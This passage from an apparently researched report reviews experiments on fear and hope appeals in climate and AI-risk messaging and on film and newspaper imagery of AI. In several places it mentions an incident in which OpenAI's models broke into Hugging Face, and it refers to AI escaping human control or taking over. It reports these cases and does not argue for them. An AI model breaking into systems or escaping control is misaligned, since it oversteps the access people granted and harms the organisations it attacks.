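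Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this on messages that asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as a tan. The average effect was −0.11 when the message mentioned death and 0.48 when it didn't. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the averages come from only 18 and six samples, and their margins of error overlap. The theory also predicts that messages about death work better after a delay, once people have stopped pushing the thought away, but the meta-analysis found no clear sign of that either.

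The theory has also done badly in replications. In a classic 1994 experiment, Americans who had written about their own death more strongly preferred a writer who praised the United States to one who criticised it. The Many Labs 4 project repeated the experiment at a number of laboratories and couldn't reproduce the result, whether or not the laboratories had advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory objected that several laboratories had tested fewer people than the project's plan required. The theory is a weak reason for campaigners to avoid mentioning death, though they may have other good reasons.

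### Gloom about the climate

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than tetanus does, because nobody can prevent it alone. In 2009 Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reported two studies of how people respond to climate images. Frightening pictures caught people's attention but did little to make them feel personally involved, while pictures that connected the climate with everyday concerns did more. People who feel involved may still not act, and a much larger experiment has since measured both opinions and effort.

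Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a post about the climate. Finally, participants could do a tedious task, searching for particular combinations of digits. Each page they completed paid for planting one real tree, up to eight.

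One of the 11 messages described the consequences of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. It raised people's stated willingness to share the post by 12.1%, more than any other message did, and was effective even among people who mostly didn't believe in climate change. The post itself offered a practical remedy, saying that cutting out meat and dairy for two meals in three could reduce food-related emissions by 60%.

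The same message reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate. Participants in the gloomy group also planted fewer trees than the control group, yet a campaigner who counted only shares would have picked their message as the best of the 11.

The result for trees fits Witte's model, since people who feel overwhelmed by a problem may see no point in planting a tree. But the messages and exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and after several minutes on them, participants may simply have wanted to finish. Vlasceanu and colleagues mention both explanations. They found less support for a third, that people who had agreed to share the post felt they had done their part, because in every group, people who were willing to share planted more trees than people who weren't.

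None of the 11 messages and exercises increased tree planting, and the largest gains on scales of 0 to 100 were 2.3 points in average belief and 2.6 points in policy support. The gains may have been small partly because average belief was already about 86. In a linked study that asked people to predict the American results, academics were no better than members of the public at predicting the effect on tree planting, and neither group was accurate compared with simple rules such as "nothing will work". These findings are probably a reason for writers on AI to be less sure that fear or hope will move the public.

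### Hope, and letters from the future

In the 63-country experiment, the message closest to a hope appeal was about the power of collective action. It strengthened belief in climate change even among doubters and raised support for climate policies among people with modest to high belief, but it didn't increase tree planting. A related message inviting people to join in and work together slightly reduced policy support among people with moderate belief and made the firmest sceptics less willing to share the post.

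Good news can also make people complacent. In a 2016 experiment by Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding, people who received an optimistic message about progress on carbon emissions saw climate change as less of a risk and were less motivated to cut emissions than people who received a pessimistic one. News that emissions are already slowing is closer to reassurance than to a hope appeal. Telling the public that AI companies are making great progress on safety may also make people complacent.

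Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, showed 1,654 American parents two versions of the year 2050, a hopeful one in which society had acted on climate change and a frightening one in which it hadn't. The control group read about both in a formal report. A second group read AI-written letters in the voice of someone living in 2050, and a third group read letters in the voice of their own future child, with the child's name and home town.

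The letters raised empathy with people in 2050 by roughly half a point. They didn't change support for a package of climate policies, where the differences from the control group were −0.01 and −0.05 on a seven-point scale. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a charity that plants trees. Donations were three or four percentage points higher after the letters, but the difference could easily be chance. The effects weren't detectably larger when the letter came from the parent's own child.

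Powdthavee and colleagues later looked for reasons. After reading the letters, parents liked the good future more and the bad future less than the control group did, but they also thought the good future less likely, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. They felt neither more hopeful nor more afraid than the control group. The letters may have made the good future attractive without making it believable, which would be a failure of response efficacy. But this finding was exploratory, and the groups may not have been fully comparable, because the researchers excluded anyone who hadn't read both futures. That left 659 people in the control group and 515 and 480 in the other two.

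Personal stories can change opinions on less familiar subjects. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote a story about their own lives after a policy failure, with an AI suggesting the next few words. In one experiment, cuts to science funding had delayed the participant's appointment with a medical specialist. In the other, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's day. Writing made both problems feel closer than reading an expert's story on the same subject did, by almost the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). But it changed attitudes more on satellite security (0.54) than on science funding (0.16).

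Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a bigger change on satellites because the subject divides people less, though part of the gap may come from the different questions the two experiments used to measure attitudes. In both experiments, the effects tended to be larger among people who knew little about the subject. Many people have firmer opinions about the climate than about AI training runs, so a vivid story might move them further on AI than the letters did on climate policy. The satellite experiment measured what people said they would support, so it can't show whether they would act on it.

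### From a vaccine to a training run

The best-supported advice is to pair a threat with a remedy that people believe in, but this is harder to do honestly for AI. Doctors know that the tetanus vaccine works, so a health campaigner can say so without misleading anyone. Nobody knows whether a pause in AI development would hold, or whether it would leave people safer when it ended. A campaigner could probably persuade more people by sounding certain, but that would be inaccurate. The campaigner could instead explain why a pause might work and what it would depend on, though researchers haven't shown that a qualified remedy motivates people as well as a sure one.

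A vaccine protects the person who has it, whatever anybody else does. A letter to a legislator about AI is only one of many, and its writer would benefit from a safer policy even without having sent it. Small personal actions have disappointed climate campaigners too. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that telling people the size of their own carbon footprint, which environmental agencies widely recommend, failed to change their behaviour. For dangers like these, people's beliefs about what the group can do may matter more than self-efficacy. Ferrara and colleagues describe a study in Namibia that added *collective efficacy*, the belief that people can succeed together, to Witte's model. The study examined whether people would take in children orphaned by AIDS, a problem too large for any one household to solve.

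People who can't control a danger may want to know what the authorities will do about it. After Chernobyl, European governments tried to reassure the public that their reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations. Only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and the effects of radiation. By analogy, warnings about AI might work better with less about the likelihood of a catastrophe and more about who could stop a dangerous training run, and how.

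The finding about single actions is easier to use. Fear had about twice the effect when the message recommended a one-time action, which suggests asking people for a signature or a phone call before asking for years of activism. This finding also comes from comparing different experiments, and a signature does less to remove the danger than a vaccination does.

Efficacy also depends on who is listening. A member of the public can't halt a training run, but a chief executive can, a legislator can help to make rules for it, and an engineer can refuse to work on it. If Witte's model is right, the same frightening message could lead the engineer to act and the member of the public to avoid thinking about the danger. On this view, it makes sense for Coxon to end with an appeal to AI researchers, and for someone briefing a minister in private to be blunt. The health experiments don't test this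 idea directly. Their participants were about 23 years old on average, and few can have been in charge of anything as dangerous as a training run.

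## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Since 2022, several teams have tested messages about AI, so writers on AI no longer have to rely on experiments about tetanus or the climate. Most of the teams surveyed people online. Only a few compared a frightening message with a hopeful one, and most measured people's stated opinions and intentions rather than their behavior.

### Fearful, hopeful and mixed messages

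In the most direct comparison, a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI risk, or none. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping human control. The fearful article covered only the risks. The hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

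The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, who had read nothing. If the four groups were the same size, that is about 27 people instead of six. The fearful article also cut the share who called the risk "extremely low" to a third of the control group's share. Most readers still chose an answer between the two extremes.

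Roniger then asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and about a six-month pause on some AI development. All three articles raised support for the agency. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were small enough to be due to chance. The fearful article raised support for a pause the most.

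It makes sense that the two policies gave different results. Someone who has just read that people are making progress on safety has a reason to think regulation would work, but less reason to think development has to stop. Compared with readers of the fearful article, readers of the hopeful one did consider regulation more effective, and they found their article more credible. Those advantages may have made up for the hopeful article's failure to cause fear, since people who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation. But this explanation relies on correlations, because Roniger could randomly assign the articles but not readers' feelings.

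People who read the fearful or the hopeful article were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. Pinker's warning about fatalism and Witte's model of fear appeals both suggest that a frightening article with no remedy would make people avoid the subject. Roniger found no sign of this in people's stated intentions.

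The study's main weakness is that it used only one article for each tone. The hopeful article contained facts about safety work that the fearful one left out, so its readers may have responded to those facts rather than to the tone. When asked about this, Roniger agreed that there were "most certainly other differences between the articles", called some of the findings exploratory, and declined to draw firm recommendations from one study. A better test would use several articles for each tone and give every reader the same facts.

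*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, about the economy rather than extinction. In late 2024, 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy were randomly assigned to read one of three statements by an imaginary politician, or no statement. The optimistic statement said that AI and automation would create jobs, and promised to promote them. The pessimistic one said that jobs would disappear and working conditions would get worse, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. The pessimistic statement combined a fear appeal with a remedy, and its threat was close to what Autor and Salomons had meant by "robocalypse".

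Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The balanced statement's effect was closer to that of the pessimistic statement, about 2 points above the average of the other two effects. Rozin and Royzman's claim that bad news dominates a mixture of good and bad would predict this, but a 2-point difference could easily be chance.

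Battiston and colleagues also measured whether participants acted. Participants could choose one of three Change.org petitions, and a link at the end of the survey took them to it. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. This gap is a good reason to be cautious about experiments that measure only intentions, including Roniger's. Among people who had read no statement, the pessimistic petition (17%) and the balanced one (16%) were about equally popular. But of the roughly 340 people who signed across the whole experiment, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

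Reading the optimistic or the balanced statement made people about three percentage points less willing to sign anything. Battiston and colleagues conclude that turning AI into a political issue changes which policies people want but makes them less inclined to campaign for those policies. More encouragingly for public discussion, the statements had the most effect on people who started with the opposite view, so they brought opinions closer together.

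### Promises that people don't believe

Hopeful messages about AI can be about reducing its danger, as in Roniger's article, or about its economic benefits, as in the optimistic statement in the three-country experiment. In two other American studies, people responded poorly to messages about economic benefits.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and showed them quotations about AI without saying whose they were. The most popular enthusiastic quotation was Altman's prediction of enormous gains from faster scientific progress, which 38% of the voters surveyed agreed with and 18% disagreed with. Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation had 32% for and 31% against. More voters, 44%, agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's complaint that AI works against "the working man".

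The most popular statement, with 60% agreement, was Pope Leo XIV's call for the people who build AI to cultivate moral discernment. It is hard to class as either fear or hope because it mentions neither a disaster nor a cure. These figures show which statements people agree with, but not which ones would change their minds, since many respondents probably already held those opinions. The survey's publisher, the Institute for Family Studies, has campaigned against federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

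Toscano and Stone also ran one randomised test, in which they told each respondent that a Democratic or Republican candidate took a particular position on AI and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Nationally, both Trump and Harris voters said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supported making AI companies liable for harm to children. Limiting states' power to regulate AI was much less popular, especially in Michigan and Louisiana. Under Witte's model, a message about a threat should also offer a remedy that people can help bring about, as voters can with liability.

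Focus groups in July and August 2026 expressed similar doubts about optimism. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes tests in which conservative and liberal men and women listened to scripts about AI and turned a dial to show how they felt about each passage. One script predicted that AI would greatly improve health, life expectancy, food production and the economy. Participants believed little of it, and they rejected the idea that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

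Powdthavee's letters from 2050 had the same problem, since they made a good future more attractive to parents but not more believable. Still, the optimistic script was a poor test of hope as Amodei uses it. Engagious wrote it to represent the opponents of safety rules, so it contained praise for AI's benefits but no explanation of how to avoid the dangers. None of these studies tested a message that combines the promise of cures with a case for caution so that people live to enjoy them.

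### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The editors of *Nature* argued in 2023 that doomsday warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this distraction hypothesis in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second in both the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their predictions before they collected the data.

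Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a short introduction. The headlines were about existential risks for one group, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation for another, and AI's benefits for the third. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

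Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely those harms were in the next ten years and how much impact they would have. If the existential headlines distracted participants from immediate harms, they would rate those harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings.

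| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
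| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and 69 tests at that threshold would produce three or four false positives on average if no headline had any effect, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

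Only the 0.42-point drop in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2 looks like distraction, and its adjusted p-value is just above the significance threshold. In the same study, people who read about extinction rated immediate harms as slightly more likely, the opposite of what distraction would cause, but that result was far from significant.

Study 3, a larger and more careful test, did not find the drop seen in Study 2. It had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, and each rated every statement about a type of risk rather than only one. The published figures imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, so an effect as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely, but a very small distraction effect is still possible.

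Participants in every group, including the control group, which no one had tried to influence, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about the same. It is hard to see how human extinction could have no more impact than biased decisions, so people may not have taken the scale, or the idea of extinction, very literally.

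These experiments are good evidence against the claim that a few headlines about extinction make readers care less about bias or fraud. They are weaker evidence on whether the two topics compete for attention, because participants can give every harm the highest rating, while someone with one evening for volunteering has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but their article bases its conclusion on the ratings.

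The experiments also measured some kinds of action and political support. Participants could support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, and Study 2 asked about policies. The article's main text gives no results for these measures, so its conclusion is about people's concerns, not what they would do. Even so, the findings count against the simplest version of the argument by Nature's editors, that the public has a fixed supply of worry and extinction uses it up.

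### Dangers close to home

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to help campaigners choose which dangers of AI to emphasize. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

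The researchers used *best-worst choice*, also called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff. Each participant saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times with different sets. Suppose someone sees messages about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Those two answers give five of the six possible comparisons, because they show that the person prefers jobs to the other three and prefers both children and weapons to extinction.

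The simplest way to score a message is

s = (B − W) ÷ N

where B is the number of times people picked it as best, W is the number of times they picked it as worst, and N is the number of times they saw it. With 1,063 people and 15 questions each, every message appeared about 3,500 times. If people picked a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times, it would score 0.2. A message that people picked equally often as best and worst would score zero.

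This method avoids a common problem with ratings, people's tendency to call everything important, but it gives only relative scores. Because each question produces exactly one best and one worst message, the 18 messages would get the same scores whether they were all inspiring or all useless, as long as people ranked them in the same order. The survey also lacked a control group that saw no messages, so it can't show that the top-scoring messages would make anyone act.

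Messages about jobs did best on average, followed closely by messages about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well. People were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst, and existential risk had the lowest score. The paper's abstract says that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

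The winning messages were also warnings, and within both themes the versions that stressed risk did best. The survey had no theme about AI's benefits, so it can't show that hopeful messages work better than fearful ones.

Messages about inequality and mental health, which are present-day concerns, did worse than messages about weapons of mass destruction, which could kill a great many people. So the usual summary, that people respond to near dangers and not to distant ones, doesn't quite fit either. One unpopular message, in which a user began to doubt what was real after using AI as a therapist, lowered the mental health theme's score. The theme's other two messages averaged zero. The researchers suspect that world events had made people think about weapons. People may also find it easier to imagine a bomb than an AI takeover because they have seen what bombs do.

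*From Catastrophic to Concrete* attributes the failure of messages about existential risk partly to people's wish to avoid thoughts of death, an idea from terror management theory. It also argues that people underestimate exponential growth and don't engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The paper acknowledges that the survey didn't test any of these explanations. The first is especially hard to reconcile with the results for the weapons messages, which presumably also reminded people of death.

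The campaigners who ran the study wanted to find messages that would mobilise the public. Their ranking may still be right, but they chose and wrote the messages, and three sentences are a small sample of what anyone could say about extinction. Their focus groups also gave reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. A compelling message about jobs can therefore lead people to retrain instead of writing to a legislator.

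Telling people that a danger is near doesn't seem to be enough to alarm them. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment that the researchers Menon and Zhang ran in March 2024. They told three groups that experts expected job-threatening AI to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. People given the 2026 date were not significantly more alarmed than those given 2060. Menon called Americans' beliefs about the risk "stubborn".

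If the same is true of extinction, Coxon's prediction about the end of the decade may have frightened people no more than a vaguer one would have. Jobs and children may do well as themes because people have a child with a phone or know somebody who could lose a job, rather than because these harms would come sooner.

### Making a danger believable

Describing a victim can make a danger feel familiar. In one experiment, researchers wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single person and one that gave statistics about the scale of the problem. 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one story each, and the researchers measured their concern about AI before and after.

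Concern rose after every story, but significantly more when the story was about one person. Readers found those stories more vivid, and the difference in vividness statistically accounted for the whole difference in concern. There was no comparison group that read no story, so some of the general rise could have come from answering the same questions twice. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two versions, because both groups answered twice.

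The most compelling of the four stories was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only one set in the future, and the other three came from news reports. People can therefore be moved by a danger that hasn't happened yet. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, however, vivid storytelling did worse than plain statements of risk. The results may differ because a one-line message has much less room than a full story to introduce a person.

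Each detail added to a story, however, makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. "An AI causes a catastrophe" is more probable than "an AI designs a nerve agent that kills a woman on her way to work", because the second is only one of the many ways the first could happen. A writer who wants to alarm people about extinction can tell a story about individual people, but should also tell readers that it is an illustration, not a forecast.

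In July 2026, Engagious tested a script that asked people to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By the second round in August, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had become public, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what the models had done. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that dangers which had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

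This is a promising result, but it comes from focus groups, and Engagious published no scores. It had also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. For example, it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that it is dehumanising, and it openly admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. Several participants then compared the story to *Terminator* and other films. The script had encouraged this comparison, which evidently didn't stop them from taking the danger seriously.

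The break-in is poor evidence that AI could or would exterminate anyone. Engagious recommends starting with current problems, then discussing the break-in, then future catastrophes, and ending with specific regulations. That order may persuade people partly because each step makes the next one feel more natural, whether or not it makes the next one more likely.

People in the first round had supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The regulations included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of dangerous incidents and a way to shut an AI down in a crisis. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. If these reactions are typical, a campaigner for testing may not need to persuade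 anyone that extinction is likely, but does need to explain why testing would work.

### An hour of argument

Most experiments give people a few headlines or a page of text. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied a longer live event. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put questions and counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

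About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unhindered. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people didn't change their estimate, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

The event had the most effect on people who were new to the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Two people are weak evidence for any explanation, but Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the argument that models trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

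The study had no control group, and its audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. People may also have felt they ought to report more concern after listening politely for an hour, even in an anonymous survey. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The results nevertheless show that a blunt prediction of extinction doesn't always make listeners reject the idea, at least when they are willing to hear the reasons for it.

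Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the general rise in confidence as a sign that people felt they understood the question better. They may be right, but an hour with one persuasive speaker is not a good reason to be much surer about a question on which experts disagree. To test whether such events are good for public discussion, researchers would also have to ask people to explain the best arguments on the other side.

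### Advice to drop both stories

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to talk about social issues, wants communicators to abandon both fear and hype. Its *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises them to explain that people design AI, choose its data and decide how to use it. It warns against portraying AI as unstoppable or as having intentions of its own. The institute hopes that people who see AI as a human product will be more willing to demand rules for it.

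The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) bases its advice on research with 8,255 people, 7,867 of whom took part in survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants in the experiments read a short message, or no message if they were in the control group, and then answered questions. One message compared AI to an echo of society's biases and connected those biases to powerful people. It raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5% relative to the control group. Two messages about the people involved in building AI reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans by roughly 4% and 6%.

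All of these messages were about bias, so the experiments can't show how best to talk about extinction. Most people had little or no experience with chatbots when the experiments began, and nobody had yet seen AI agents break into a company. The institute tested 32 messages and published effects only for a handful that support its recommendations. If it compared every message with the control group on all five sets of questions, about eight of the 160 comparisons would have been statistically significant by chance.

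One of the three experiments came close to testing hope against blame, and both together against either alone. Some participants read that "together, we can create a better future" in which AI benefits everyone, some read a criticism of companies that put profit first, and others read both. But the published graphs don't show the effects of any of these messages.

The FrameWorks Institute's evidence on existential fears comes from interviews and focus groups. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. The institute reports that they seemed reassured after reading that AI finds patterns in data but has no awareness or consciousness, and that they began to talk about AI as something people could control. It counts this as a success because the conversation could then move on to bias.

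However, the reassurance is misleading as a response to the risk of a takeover, because that risk doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. The definition calms people without addressing what worried them. It may improve a discussion of policing or health insurance, but someone who later learns about the break-in at Hugging Face could reasonably feel that the definition had left out something important.

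The emphasis on human responsibility is easier to defend, and it can be applied to extinction as well as bias. People at OpenAI chose to test their models' hacking skills and to remove the guardrails first. A writer can say so without claiming that the models did only what people wanted. This would also make the danger seem less inevitable, because people could have chosen differently. No experiment has yet tested such a message about existential risk.

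### The studies compared

The table lists the main comparison in each study. "Near" and "distant" describe both how familiar a harm is and when it might happen.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roniger | Fearful, hopeful or mixed article, or none | Perceived risk and policy support | Fear raised perceived risk and support for a pause most; all three articles raised support for regulation |
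| Battiston and colleagues | Optimistic, pessimistic or balanced economic statement, or none | Demand for policy and willingness to sign a petition | Pessimism raised demand most; optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign |
| Toscano and Stone | Anonymous quotations about AI | Agreement | A call for moral discernment was the most popular, and praise of AI as a moral duty the least |
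| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines on existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, or none | Ratings of AI's harms | No consistent sign that extinction distracts people from immediate harms |
| *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | 18 messages on six themes | Best-worst choice | Jobs and children came first, existential risk last |
| Menon and Zhang | Job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or no date | Alarm | Nearer dates made no significant difference |
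| Stories about victims | One victim or statistics | Concern about AI | One victim raised concern more |
| Engagious | Executives' warnings or the Hugging Face incident | Focus groups' reactions | The incident made catastrophic risks more plausible |
| Kestin and Soares | Before and after a talk on extinction | Estimated probability of disaster | The average rose by about six points, and newcomers' estimates rose most |
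| FrameWorks Institute | Messages about bias, or none | Understanding of AI and bias | Explaining human involvement and social bias improved understanding |

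## How films and news pictures shape what people expect of AI

Most people saw AI in films long before they heard about it from researchers. Many critics think films have given the public a false idea of the danger. They say people learn from films to picture AI as vengeful robots, and newspapers print pictures of the same robots above articles about quite different technology. In their view, readers come to expect such machines, and then either fear the wrong thing or dismiss the whole subject as fiction.

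Some people who campaign on AI risk share the complaint. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer technology away from disaster, recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that at first "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". The account is plausible, but its claims about films, newspapers and audiences need separate evidence, since newspapers could print a picture every day without changing readers' minds.

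### From *R.U.R.* to *The Terminator*

In 1920 the Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R.*, a play about a factory that mass-produces artificial servants. The play introduced the word "robot", and its robots rise up and slaughter humanity. Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* points out that the characters already argue about why machines might rebel. Dr Gall, a scientist at the factory, blames himself for making the robots more like people, after which they learned to hate. Helena, who campaigns for robots' rights, had persuaded him to do it because she was afraid of them. The commercial director thinks the company made too many robots.

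Čapek insisted in a letter that he had imagined his robots as biological machines, not metal ones, according to Centauri Dreams' *Robot at 100* (2021). The robots also stood for the working class, and their makers were caricatures of greedy capitalists. Later storytellers kept the robots' uprising but mostly stopped using robots to represent workers.

HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has no body apart from the spaceship it runs. In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat, so "a body and a grudge" describes the robots of *R.U.R.* better than it describes Skynet. *The Matrix* (1999) also has hostile machines, but films and television have had plenty of friendly ones too, such as Data in *Star Trek* and Jarvis in the Marvel films. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) note in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication,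 and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* that earlier writers thought the menacing machines overshadowed the friendly ones but hadn't counted them systematically.

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs.

| Hope | Fear it can turn into |
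|---|---|
| Immortality: AI lets people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity |
| Ease: nobody has to work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people's work |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns against its owners |

Whether the hope or the fear in a pair comes true depends on who has control. A country that controls a military AI has power over its enemies, but if it loses control, it may face an uprising, which is roughly the plot of *The Terminator*. Similarly, people who own the machines can stop working and enjoy the ease, while people who depend on a wage may lose their jobs.

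It is hard to replace frightening messages with hopeful ones, because many hopes for AI remind people of the matching fear. A promise that machines will do all the work may make one reader think of free time and another of losing their job. We can't tell from these pairs of hopes and fears which one a reader will think of, or how many people have come across each story.

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars with an interest in AI's future in the summer of 2020. The scholars complained that the best-known stories portray AI either as the answer to every problem or as a threat, through superintelligence and unemployment. They wanted more stories about ordinary uses, such as watering a lawn, caring for old people or tracking bird migration, and about people harmed by biased systems. One social scientist wanted the public to remember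 that the technology that detects movement in drone video also helps hospitals with scans.

Chubb and colleagues recorded what these scholars believed was missing but didn't check it against books and films. The scholars are probably right that few blockbusters are about everyday subjects such as lawns, because even a hopeful story seems to need something to go wrong. For example, the Future of Life Institute helped set up a scriptwriting contest for hopeful stories about AI. According to Scientific American, the winning script was set in a town where AI serves everyone equally, and a murder shakes the residents.

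### What newspapers print

Critics have a good case against stock pictures. In AIhub's *Images of AI between fiction and function* (2025), the results of an image search for "artificial intelligence" are full of human brains, blue light and white humanoid robots. Maggie Mustaklem, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, said in the Reuters Institute interview *What's wrong with the robots?* that most journalists depend on photo libraries that offer little else. Mustaklem compared a picture of a robot above an article about language models to a photo of a pear above an article about apples.

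But an image search doesn't show which pictures editors choose. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) examined the images printed in six German newspapers and magazines: Süddeutsche Zeitung, Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Die Welt, Die Tageszeitung, Der Spiegel and Die Zeit. The sample was 818 images from articles with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline or subtitle. There were 150 from 2019 and 668 from the year beginning in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out.

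| What the images showed | 2019 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 45% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
| Computers | 9% | 13% |

In both periods, the pictures mainly showed people, usually those the article was about, who were often scientists, managers or artists. Only 8% of the articles about generative AI, such as ChatGPT, had a picture of a robot.

These percentages are shares of all the objects in the images, because one image can show both a person and a robot. Robots made up about 35 of 219 objects in 2019 (16%) and 67 of 1,009 in the later period (7%). Their share fell by more than half, but their number nearly doubled because the papers printed many more pictures. A regular reader may well have seen more robots after ChatGPT than before. The robots also became more alike, with 80% humanoid in 2019 and 97% in the later period.

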